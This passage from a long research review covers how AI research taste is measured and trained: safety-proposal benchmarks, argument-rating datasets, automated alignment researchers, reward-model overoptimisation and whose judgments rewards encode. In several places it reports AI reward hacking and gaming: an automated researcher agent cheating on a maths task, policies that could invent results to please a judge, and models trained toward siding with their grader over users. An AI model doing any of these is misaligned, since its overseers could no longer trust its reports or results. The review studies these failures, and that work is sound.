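| Proposals for the same question (18 pairs) | 31% | 47% | 82% |

Judges were told that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should consider the idea itself, but the models often ignored this. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each answered it, against 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points on average. A disproportionate share of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers therefore comes from the 18 same-question pairs and a mistake that better training might fix.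 On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5's best result was only seven points below the human estimate.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average, and the models most affected tended to score lower. Some of this change was inconsistency unrelated to order, because several models' answers also moved by more than ten points when the researchers repeated the same query.

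Small changes to the instructions could change how the models ranked. Opus 5 scored 51% when it predicted a named researcher's choice but 62% when it gave its own opinion. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgments raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% and lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Models that saw examples often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

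Another test suggests that the models gave novelty too little weight. Five models picked the more important, the more tractable and the more novel proposal in each pair. Their overall preferences closely followed their importance picks (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those picks had little connection with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty picks matched the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51), yet had almost no positive influence on their overall preferences. Unlike the medical evaluators who marked down novel proposals, these researchers seem to have favoured them, perhaps because they were instructed to penalise ideas that others had already published.

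### Is the comparison with people fair?

The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which is very little time to judge months of work. The models typically used a few thousand words of reasoning or less and couldn't search the literature. Models that scored low might do better with more time and better tools, and experts who judged more carefully might score above 77%.

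In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors that a model had written them. People had chosen the two from a set of 40. One came last, but the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that either was AI-written. Baig and colleagues take this partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly as a sign that hurried reviewing has limits.

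Critics also object that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, while the models could not. The benchmark's creators reply that a model trained to reason should have more efficient ways to use its thinking time than imitating a conversation. But they accept that it would be more accurate to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Their reply is reasonable for Fable 5, which benefited from longer reasoning, but less so for the models that didn't. It would be easy to test whether having several models debate the proposals helps.

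The 77% is also limited to pairs on which one researcher saw a clear winner, so it doesn't show that a typical researcher would beat a model at choosing between two ordinary proposals.

Baig and colleagues use human judgment as the ground truth, so the benchmark tests whether a model could substitute for a colleague's opinion, not whether that opinion is correct. A model with a perfect score would share any mistakes that safety researchers have in common.

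### Judging arguments instead of projects

Experts may agree more when the question is narrower. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects criticisms of positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, along with experts' ratings of how well each criticism works. The premise is that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true may still agree on whether a particular objection weakens the case for it.

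In one example, the position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic says that the first premise already contains an "ought". This criticism fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critic locates the moral claim in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated the first criticism between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 and the second between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 rated the first 0.9.

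To test agreement, four to six people rated the same 52 criticisms, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, measured as a weighted average of the differences on several criteria. Afterwards, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. Raters could agree on how strong a criticism was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. The average included each person's own rating, which makes the agreement look somewhat closer than it was.

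This looks like better agreement than there was on the proposals, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The raters had roughly twice as much discussion per item. They could also check much of an argument by thinking about it, while the value of a proposal depends on how experiments will turn out. But Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the criticisms, so a model that does well has mostly learned to predict one careful expert's ratings.

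By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 criticisms. The research group Epoch AI reports each model's score on it as the correlation between the model's ratings and the average expert rating, multiplied by 100. Because the experts are inconsistent, a perfect judge would score about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with one of logical consistency and one of decision theory. Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

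Opus 5 leads on judging arguments but scores near chance on the main version of TASTE. Judging arguments may be a different skill from judging projects. TASTE may also be too small and too sensitive to its instructions to measure Opus 5's ability, especially since Opus 5 scored 62% when it gave its own opinion. In the arguments test, the criticisms that models wrote are mostly poor and the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote are mostly strong, so a model could score well partly by recognising the style.

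### Completing safety papers

A published paper can also serve as an answer key. In one experiment, models received the main finding of each of four recent safety papers, without the other experiments, and proposed what should come next. Each model could make up to 64 proposals per paper, and an AI judge counted how many of the hidden experiments the proposals matched.

The results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. Five of those seven concerned the same training technique, so a model that missed one idea could lose most of the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Fable 5, had a higher average on all four papers.

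Published work is a convenient standard, but a model that proposed a better experiment than the one the researchers ran would get no credit for it. The test also allows 64 attempts with no penalty for bad ones, so it measures how widely a model can search more than how well it can choose. A model with poor taste could do well by listing every standard check.

### When success can be measured

Anthropic's automated researchers did far better than these results might suggest, but on a problem with a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

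(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The score is the student's improvement over its teacher, divided by the improvement it could make with perfect teaching. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student gets 75% but could reach 80% with perfect teaching, the score is 0.75. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adapting earlier methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after working for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

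The best method also worked well on mathematics (0.94). It worked less well on coding (0.47), but still scored twice the human result. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents also looked for ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic's researchers caught this and disqualified the result.

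Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste, because agents that can test ideas with little effort don't need to know in advance which ones will work. The experiment supports this for problems with a fast, reliable score, but researchers chose both the problem and the measure. They also gave each agent a different starting point. Without this, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

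The later work by Chen and colleagues, in which agents beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing bad behaviour, has the same limit. They argue that such tasks are comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works. But a benchmark can leave out the behaviour that matters most, and someone has to judge whether it does. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the results, called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can now measure many common failures.

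*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research, which depends on judgment, rather than with running experiments. Developers could automate most experiments and still need people to decide what to measure. That would free researchers for the harder work, but it could also produce a lot of progress on whatever is easiest to score.

### Could the test speed up other AI research?

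Some critics worry that a benchmark for judging safety proposals also measures research taste in general. If Anthropic trains its models to do well on it, the models might get better at making AI more powerful, which would leave safety researchers with less time.

TASTE's creators reply that companies will improve taste on easily measured problems anyway, since those provide plenty of feedback. They doubt that training for one hard-to-verify benchmark improves judgment on others, because models would probably be much stronger by now if it did. They also expect their method of collecting judgments to help safety researchers most, but concede that it could be useful elsewhere and that skills may transfer more easily in future.

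Cooper and colleagues make a broader case for such tests. They think it is worth improving the skills that safety work needs most, because what matters is how early AI can do useful safety work compared with when it becomes dangerous. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) adds that companies already have benchmarks for automating the research that makes AI more capable, and wants the safety community to build its own.

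How far taste transfers affects both sides of this dispute. If a model's judgment of safety proposals doesn't carry over to other research, the benchmark poses little danger, but training on it may not help much with unfamiliar safety problems either. If it does carry over, training would be more useful both for safety and for building stronger AI. The benchmark creators' position is easiest to defend if taste transfers widely within safety research but not far beyond it, which nobody has tested.

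## What goes wrong when a system is trained to please a learned judge?

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote EURISKO, a program that invented new concepts and new rules of thumb for inventing more. It gave every concept and rule a numerical worth and recorded its creator. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes a run in which the worth of one new rule kept rising, as if the program had made an important discovery. The rule did nothing useful. It searched for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat had to put part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

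That repair worked because the fault was in the bookkeeping. A learned judge's faults are in its judgment, so they can't be fixed by protecting one small part of it. Even if a policy that proposes research never tampers with the judge, training will make it produce more proposals like any that happen to score higher than they deserve.

### Why an accurate judge can mislead

A judge's accuracy on human-written papers is a poor guide to its accuracy on a policy's output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes several kinds of error that matter once a policy trains against a judge.

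Random error is the mildest. Suppose a judge's score is a proposal's true quality plus noise that varies just as much, and both follow a normal distribution. This judge gets 75% of random pairs right, which is respectable. If it picks the best of 1,000 proposals, the winner will on average score 4.6 points above the mean but be only 2.3 points better than the mean, where a point is one standard deviation of true quality. A perfect judge would find a proposal 3.2 points better. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

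Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

which is one half here. Noise of this kind wastes some of the selection, but quality still rises with the score.

Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, a judge may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any the judge learned from, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. Length may also not be what made the original answers better, since informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

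Research papers probably contain many signals like this. An abstract that reports large improvements on several benchmarks may well attract citations, because somebody ran the experiments and the method worked. A detailed evaluation plan often means that somebody thought hard about the project. These signals are informative in human papers because they take work to produce honestly. A language model can write either passage in seconds without doing that work, so a judge that relies on these signals can be accurate on human papers but badly wrong about the policy's.

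### Quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. Collecting enough human opinions would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary requests. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

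They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. For each output, take the natural logarithm of the new policy's probability of producing it divided by the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's outputs. If the starting model gave an answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence.

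When the judge simply picks the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and true quality follows

quality = d(α − βd).

When the policy learns by reinforcement learning, it follows

quality = d(α − β log d).

The starting model's average quality is set to zero. The constant α reflects how much quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the judge's errors then reduce it. Both constants depend on the judge.

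With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula (illustrative values, not Gao and colleagues' own), the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where quality peaks at α²/(4β) = 1. Reaching d = 2 corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
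| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is barely better than choosing from four. With about 24 million, quality would be back at zero, the same as taking the first answer the model wrote. The judge's score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on 60,000.

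Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak quality is 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. Distances can't be compared directly between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further for the same improvement. At equal judge scores the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

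Larger judges had a smaller β, which suggests that they made fewer errors for a policy to exploit. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and training them on the same comparisons four times didn't help. That threshold is probably out of date, since the model behind the best citation judge did far better than chance before any training on citations. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, but the experiment covered only two sizes.

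Training without a separate judge doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and finds that the overoptimisation formula from reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, presumably because the policy exaggerated other features instead.

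### How far the labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. For responses whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it proves that no policy can raise average quality by more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling, and more labels raise it very slowly. If every response is relevant to every request (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

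In experiments where a model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the humans, peak quality grew roughly as predicted. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape.

The theory predicts that quality will level off, but not fall, when a policy is trained against an ideal judge. An ideal judge would score any text it had no information about as average, so it would never draw the policy towards strange text. Real judges extrapolate and give some strange text high scores, so quality can fall.

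All these experiments treat a model's opinion as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this omits another source of overoptimisation, the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. That gap may be the larger source in research, since experts' excitement about AI-written ideas fell so far once people had carried out the ideas.

### An idea generator trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained their idea generator on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. Its reward came from a tournament in which the citation judge compared the generator's ideas for the same paper with one another.

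The average reward in the tournament can't show whether training is improving the ideas, because every win for one idea is a loss for another. The average is always one half, whether the ideas are brilliant or useless. A flaw that all the ideas share doesn't lower any idea's reward. If the judge ranks five ideas consistently, they get 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 even when they are nearly identical, and training then amplifies whatever small difference put one of them first.

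Tong and colleagues therefore needed an outside test. For 200 papers, the trained generator and its starting model each proposed an idea, and three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided by majority vote which had more potential impact. The larger of two trained generators won 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in its training was the same small language model without the citation training, it won 73.0%. On 200 papers from later in 2025, the win rates were 83.0% and 70.5%.

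Training the judge on citations therefore produced a better generator, at least in the graders' opinion. But an unchanged generator would win about half the time, and measured from that baseline, using an ordinary language model as the judge had already produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. This may be because general-purpose models already contain a good deal of information about which research is promising, or because training against any language model produces text that other language models rate highly.

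Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. The generator's win rate would have risen whether its ideas had improved or it had learned to write abstracts that language models overrate. A better test would be to save versions of the generator from several stages of training and have people carry out a few ideas from each. It would show overoptimisation if the quality of the ideas rose and then fell while the win rate kept climbing.

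In a second comparison, the generator competed with the three graders themselves, and its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested models on tasks from the group's own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the graders had the same bias, they would have favored their own output over the generator's, and 54.2% may be too low. This bias would be a serious fault in a judge choosing between its own model's proposals and a person's.

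### Polish, repackaging and experiments nobody ran

Gu and colleagues warn more explicitly that a policy trained on a researcher's taste could earn high scores with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or false claims to have completed experiments. They do not count how often these problems occur, but they built their system, TIGER, to discourage them.

TIGER trains a small policy for each of its five raters, the two PhD researchers and the three AI models. Before the judge scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language, so that persuasive wording alone earns nothing. A further model rates the original from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature and the facts, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is

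R = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty.

Each quality penalty is (4 − rating)/4. An idea with a taste score of 4.5 and a rating of 3 on each of the five qualities gets 4.5 − 5 × 0.25 = 3.25, if its format and length are fine.

A higher taste score can outweigh these penalties. Inventing results could cut an idea's faithfulness rating from 3 to 0, which would lower its total reward by 0.75. If the invention raised the taste score by more than that, the total reward would still go up. Gains of this size are possible, since training raised the average taste score from two of the AI raters by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 7.

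Gu and colleagues removed parts one at a time from the policy trained on the taste of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to see which mattered. Terra then compared ideas from each reduced version with ideas from the full version on 76 requests.

| Compared with the full version | Full version wins | Other version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Without the quality ratings | 69 | 7 |
| Without the taste score | 51 | 25 |
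| Without plain rewriting | 45 | 31 |
| Untrained starting model | 60 | 16 |
| Starting model, best of 8 by taste score | 60 | 16 |

Removing the quality ratings did far more harm than removing the taste score. Some of the results for plain rewriting could be luck, but this one couldn't. The full version also lost fewer comparisons to the taste-only policy, which was trained without quality ratings, than to the untrained model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the untrained model would beat the taste-only policy about 72% of the time.

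If that is right, training on the taste score alone made the policy worse, according to the same rater whose taste the judge had learned. This would be the clearest case so far of overoptimisation in research ideas. But nobody directly compared the policy before and after this training, the estimated gap is only about two standard errors, and the rater was a language model. Gu and colleagues also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so only the quality, format and length checks constrained the policy.

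One published pair of ideas shows how hard it is to tell improvement from exploitation. Asked for ideas on building practice environments for AI agents, the untrained model proposed a system with changing conditions and several agents. The judge trained on the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 3.27. After training, the policy proposed comparing environments that enforce explicit rules with environments where a language model improvises the consequences of each action, and this scored 4.64. The second idea is narrower and easier to test, but it also names ten existing systems, benchmarks or methods, while the first names none. A judge could be rewarding the sharper question or the named references, and rewriting the ideas in plain prose would not show which, because it would keep both.

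The two PhD researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, in 36 of 60 comparisons. If they had chosen at random, the policy would have done at least this well about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging for such a small policy, but it is based only on the researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out these ideas either.

A judge trained on citations can also reward a generator for choosing fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues' judge doesn't rely on topic alone, but it may still use topic when it can, and the generator has some freedom to steer a follow-up towards whatever is popular. The generator's source papers were already among the most cited of 2025, and nobody has checked whether training moved its ideas further towards popular topics.

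### Ten versions of the same idea

A policy can also become repetitive, even if each of its ideas is good. A judge that compares only two ideas at a time can't account for the fact that the tenth version of an idea is worth less than the first.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a judge's preference for one kind of project. When training balances the judge's score against distance from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(b × score), where b sets the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model proposes ten kinds of project equally often, and the judge scores one kind 2 points above the rest. With b = 1, that kind's share rises from 10% to 45%. With b = 2, it rises to 86%. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, and may even be right to rank this kind highest, but with b = 2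 a laboratory that wanted ten different projects would get eight or nine of the same kind.

Neither generator is rewarded for variety. Tong and colleagues leave recognising distinctive and diverse ideas to future work. Models can also produce similar ideas without this kind of training. Anthropic's automated researchers settled on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point, and Epoch AI found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Training against a judge would probably narrow the range of ideas further.

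### Learning what the grader wants

So far the policy has found the judge's mistakes by trial and error. A capable model might instead work out what the judge scores highly and aim for that. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning pushes models toward doing what their grader wants rather than what their users or developers want. Models with either aim usually behave alike, because the grader usually rewards what users want. The study therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later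 versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

This is worrying for research proposals. A policy could learn that its judge rewards, say, mathematical complexity, and supply it even when a researcher asks for the simplest possible test. Its proposals would appear to show good taste, and the judge's high scores would hide the problem. But the experiment didn't involve proposals. It shows how a model tends to act on beliefs about what its grader rewards, but because the researchers planted those beliefs, it doesn't show how often models form them on their own.

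In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of why reward-seeking might spread. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Working out what the judge rewards is useful in every field, unlike knowing what makes a good chemistry experiment. If the prediction holds and one policy is trained on dozens of fields, each with its own judge, its skill at pleasing judges could improve faster than its skill in any of the fields. This would be an awkward trade-off, because variety is normally a good way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. Nobody has tested the prediction on research taste.

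### What helps, and how much

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* implies that the permitted KL divergence from the starting model should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a judge trained on a few hundred expert choices supports much less optimisation than one trained on 700,000 citation pairs. It is hard to know when to stop, because the judge's score doesn't show when quality has peaked. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It raised the judge's score at a given distance from the starting model but not the true quality, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

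Another option is to leave the model untrained and use the judge only to filter its ideas. The model then can't learn to seek the judge's approval, and people can read the shortlist before anyone acts on it. But filtering is still optimisation, as the table of best-of-n results shows, and a model can write 60,000 ideas to choose from at almost no cost. Filtering also can't find an idea that the model would never have written. In TIGER, picking the best of eight ideas by taste score did no better against the trained policy than taking the model's first idea. That comparison isn't quite fair to filtering, because the trained policy also had the benefit of the quality ratings and the filter didn't.

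TIGER's quality ratings are an example of using several judges, and they seem to have helped more than anything else in the system. A cautious way to combine judges is to take the lowest score, so that a proposal scores well only if every judge rates it highly. If each of three judges overrates 10% of weak proposals and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one weak proposal in a thousand. If they learned from the same labels, the figure could be close to one in ten. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that combining reward models reduces this kind of exploitation without eliminating it. TIGER's policy, taste judges, rewriter and quality rater all come from one family of models, Qwen, so they may share the same errors. Taking the lowest score also has a particular drawback for research, because it marks down any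 proposal that the judges disagree about, which will include some of the most original ones.

Fresh human labels deal with the problem more directly. People judge the policy's current outputs, including those that fool the old judge, and a new judge is trained on their labels. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new judge for each, adds βd log k to the final quality. In the reinforcement-learning example above, replacing the judge once, halfway, would raise quality at the old peak from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it implies that quality would keep rising without limit as rounds were added. It also assumes that the labels are right. If researchers fall for ideas that sound novel, each new judge will learn the same weakness. Experts' time is also scarce, which is why Gu and colleagues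 designed TIGER to need no new ratings during training.

Carrying out some of the ideas is the only one of these remedies that provides evidence beyond opinion, but it also takes the most work. Suppose 60% of the ideas a judge accepts would succeed, compared with 40% of those it rejects. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 95 ideas in each group. At the 100 hours per project that researchers spent in the study of prompting ideas, that is about 19,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work. AI agents can now run small computing experiments with far less work, as Kanke's did with 415 of them, but this favours ideas that are quick to test. A judge corrected only by quick experiments could become reliable about those ideas without improving on projects that take years. The sample also has to include ideas that the judge ranked low, because otherwise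 nobody will find out which good ideas it has been rejecting.

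## Whose taste does the reward encode?

A policy trained on somebody's choices could propose thousands of projects that suit that person, so it matters who did the choosing. The judges and tests described so far take their labels from six kinds of source:

| Labels | Whose choices they record | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Citation counts | Researchers who publish | People who use research but don't publish |
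| Journal tiers | Reviewers, editors and whoever ranked the journals | Authors whose work no journal accepted |
| Recruited experts' scores | A handful of people | The rest of the field |
| Ratings against a rubric | The rubric's author and whoever applies it | People who care about something it omits |
| AI raters' opinions | Language models | Researchers |
| One person's ratings | That researcher | Everybody else |

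Researchers who publish more have more influence on citation counts. Someone who writes ten papers a year with forty references each gives 400 citations a year, ten times as many as someone who writes one such paper. A doctor who changes a treatment because of a paper adds nothing to its citation count. Tong and colleagues think that scientific taste is largely concentrated among highly experienced researchers, which is hard to reconcile with labels that count a first-year student's citation as much as anyone's.

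The journal-tier labels reflect the judgment of the reviewers and editors who decided where each article appeared, and of Gong and colleagues, who set the tiers. In management, experts on the team placed the 19 journals in tiers, and in the other fields the team made the final decision on the tier boundaries. The training data contain only published articles, so ideas that every journal rejected don't appear even as examples of weak work. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental research and dominant paradigms.

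Baig and colleagues recruited their ten safety researchers from MATS, a fellowship programme, and Constellation, an independent research centre. All ten do empirical work and none had more than four years' experience, so the benchmark has no labels from theorists or from the field's most senior people. One of the ten supplied about two-fifths of the final labels.

Whoever writes a rubric decides what counts and how much. In TIGER, the idea generator built by Gu and colleagues, each of five quality ratings can subtract at most one point from the reward. The choice to penalize a loss of novelty as much as an equal loss of feasibility is a matter of taste.

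All six sources leave out most of the people who pay for research or live with its results. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher argued that a research agenda should match what representatives of the whole society would choose after learning what each line of work could offer. The public has a stronger claim to a say in medical priorities than in which proof technique a mathematician should try, but none of these sources gives the public a say in either.

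### Who writes the options

People can choose only among the options they are given, and language models now write many of those options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals that the safety researchers judged, and five models wrote the 2,000 ideas that Gu and colleagues' raters scored.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the kinds of ideas that models and people produce. For each of 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, an AI system identified four to eight earlier studies that the paper had probably built on. Nine models then read those studies' titles and abstracts, and each proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, by why the work was needed and how it would be done.

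A wish to connect separate bodies of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Even the closest model would have to change the motivation of about 35% of its ideas to match the human mix of motivations.

The set-up probably exaggerates this difference. Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which invites an answer that connects them. The human researchers had also read far more than eight abstracts. But people who build training sets often use similar prompts, and labelers can only choose among the options those prompts produce. If half the options connect existing literatures, the labels will mostly show which connections people like. A researcher who would rather measure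 something nobody has measured may never be offered that option.

### The case for a common standard

Tong and colleagues defend pooled labels by appealing to David Hume's idea that the joint verdict of qualified judges sets the standard of taste. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling, not a property of the object, but argued that some people's feelings are better guides than others'. He thought good critics have good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparable works and freedom from prejudice.

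Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom, which proves that both men had noticed something real.

In research, an experimental result can confirm experienced people's judgment or show that they have noticed very little, as when 25 language-processing researchers did no better than chance at predicting which methods would work. When no result is available, the qualified judges have to be identified in another way. The usual signs are publications, citations and senior posts, but a field awards all of these according to its existing taste, so using them to choose the judges of that taste is circular.

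A shared standard still has practical advantages. An agency that turns down most applicants owes them reasons that don't depend on which reviewer they got. People can also criticise a shared standard and change it, which is harder when every decision follows a different person's preferences.

Hume didn't expect complete agreement even among good critics. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no point in asking which preference was correct. Similarly, a new student might want a quick success while a laboratory head wants a ten-year challenge, and there may be no point in asking which of them is right.

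### The case against one

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn went further and argued that science benefits from such differences. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn named five values that scientists share when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists who share these values can still choose different theories, because they can interpret the same value differently and the values can conflict.

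Copernicus's astronomy shows both problems. His system was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense, because it used fewer circles to explain in outline why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Ptolemy's system was also more consistent with the physics of the time, which a moving Earth contradicted. Two astronomers could therefore hold all five values and still reasonably disagree about which system was better.

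Kuhn thought this disagreement spreads risk. New theories usually start with serious faults. If every scientist followed the same rule, either everyone would adopt a new theory before anyone had tested it properly or nobody would develop it far enough to find out whether it worked. When people weigh the values differently, a few take up the new theory early while others keep improving the old one. His argument about theories applies at least as well to proposals, which nobody has tested yet.

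On this view, a judge that averages researchers' weights removes differences that the field needs. But Kuhn's argument doesn't show that fields have the right amount of disagreement. Much of the disagreement between reviewers is noise, which also spreads effort across projects, but at random.

### Can any rule combine the criteria?

Kuhn believed that there are many acceptable ways to balance the values. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), argued that there may be none. Okasha's argument borrows a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning voters' rankings into one consistent overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

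- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two, and not on where they put C.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Okasha applies Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters. Suppose three proposals rank A, B, C on depth, B, C, A on parsimony, and C, A, B on importance. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so ranking the proposals by majority produces a cycle. The theorem implies that any other rule will break at least one of Arrow's conditions, for instance by letting importance alone decide the ranking.

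Okasha suggested a solution that the economist Amartya Sen had developed for voting, which uses more information than rankings. If the criteria are scored on comparable scales, a rule can add up the scores. Fan and colleagues do this when they score proposals from 0 to 3 and multiply each score by a weight. But the weights mean little until somebody decides that a 3 for depth and a 3 for parsimony represent comparable achievements. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga (2015) doubted that Sen's solution applies to scientific theories.

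Michael Morreau (2015) rejected the first condition instead. Voters can change their minds about candidates, but if one theory is simpler than another, it stays simpler whatever the evidence shows. A rule doesn't need to handle rankings that could never occur, so Arrow's proof doesn't apply. This reply is stronger for simplicity than for tractability, which changes when somebody builds a better instrument. Escaping the proof also doesn't supply a good rule, and a judge of research proposals needs one that can handle whatever proposals a policy generates.

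### Pooling is a voting rule

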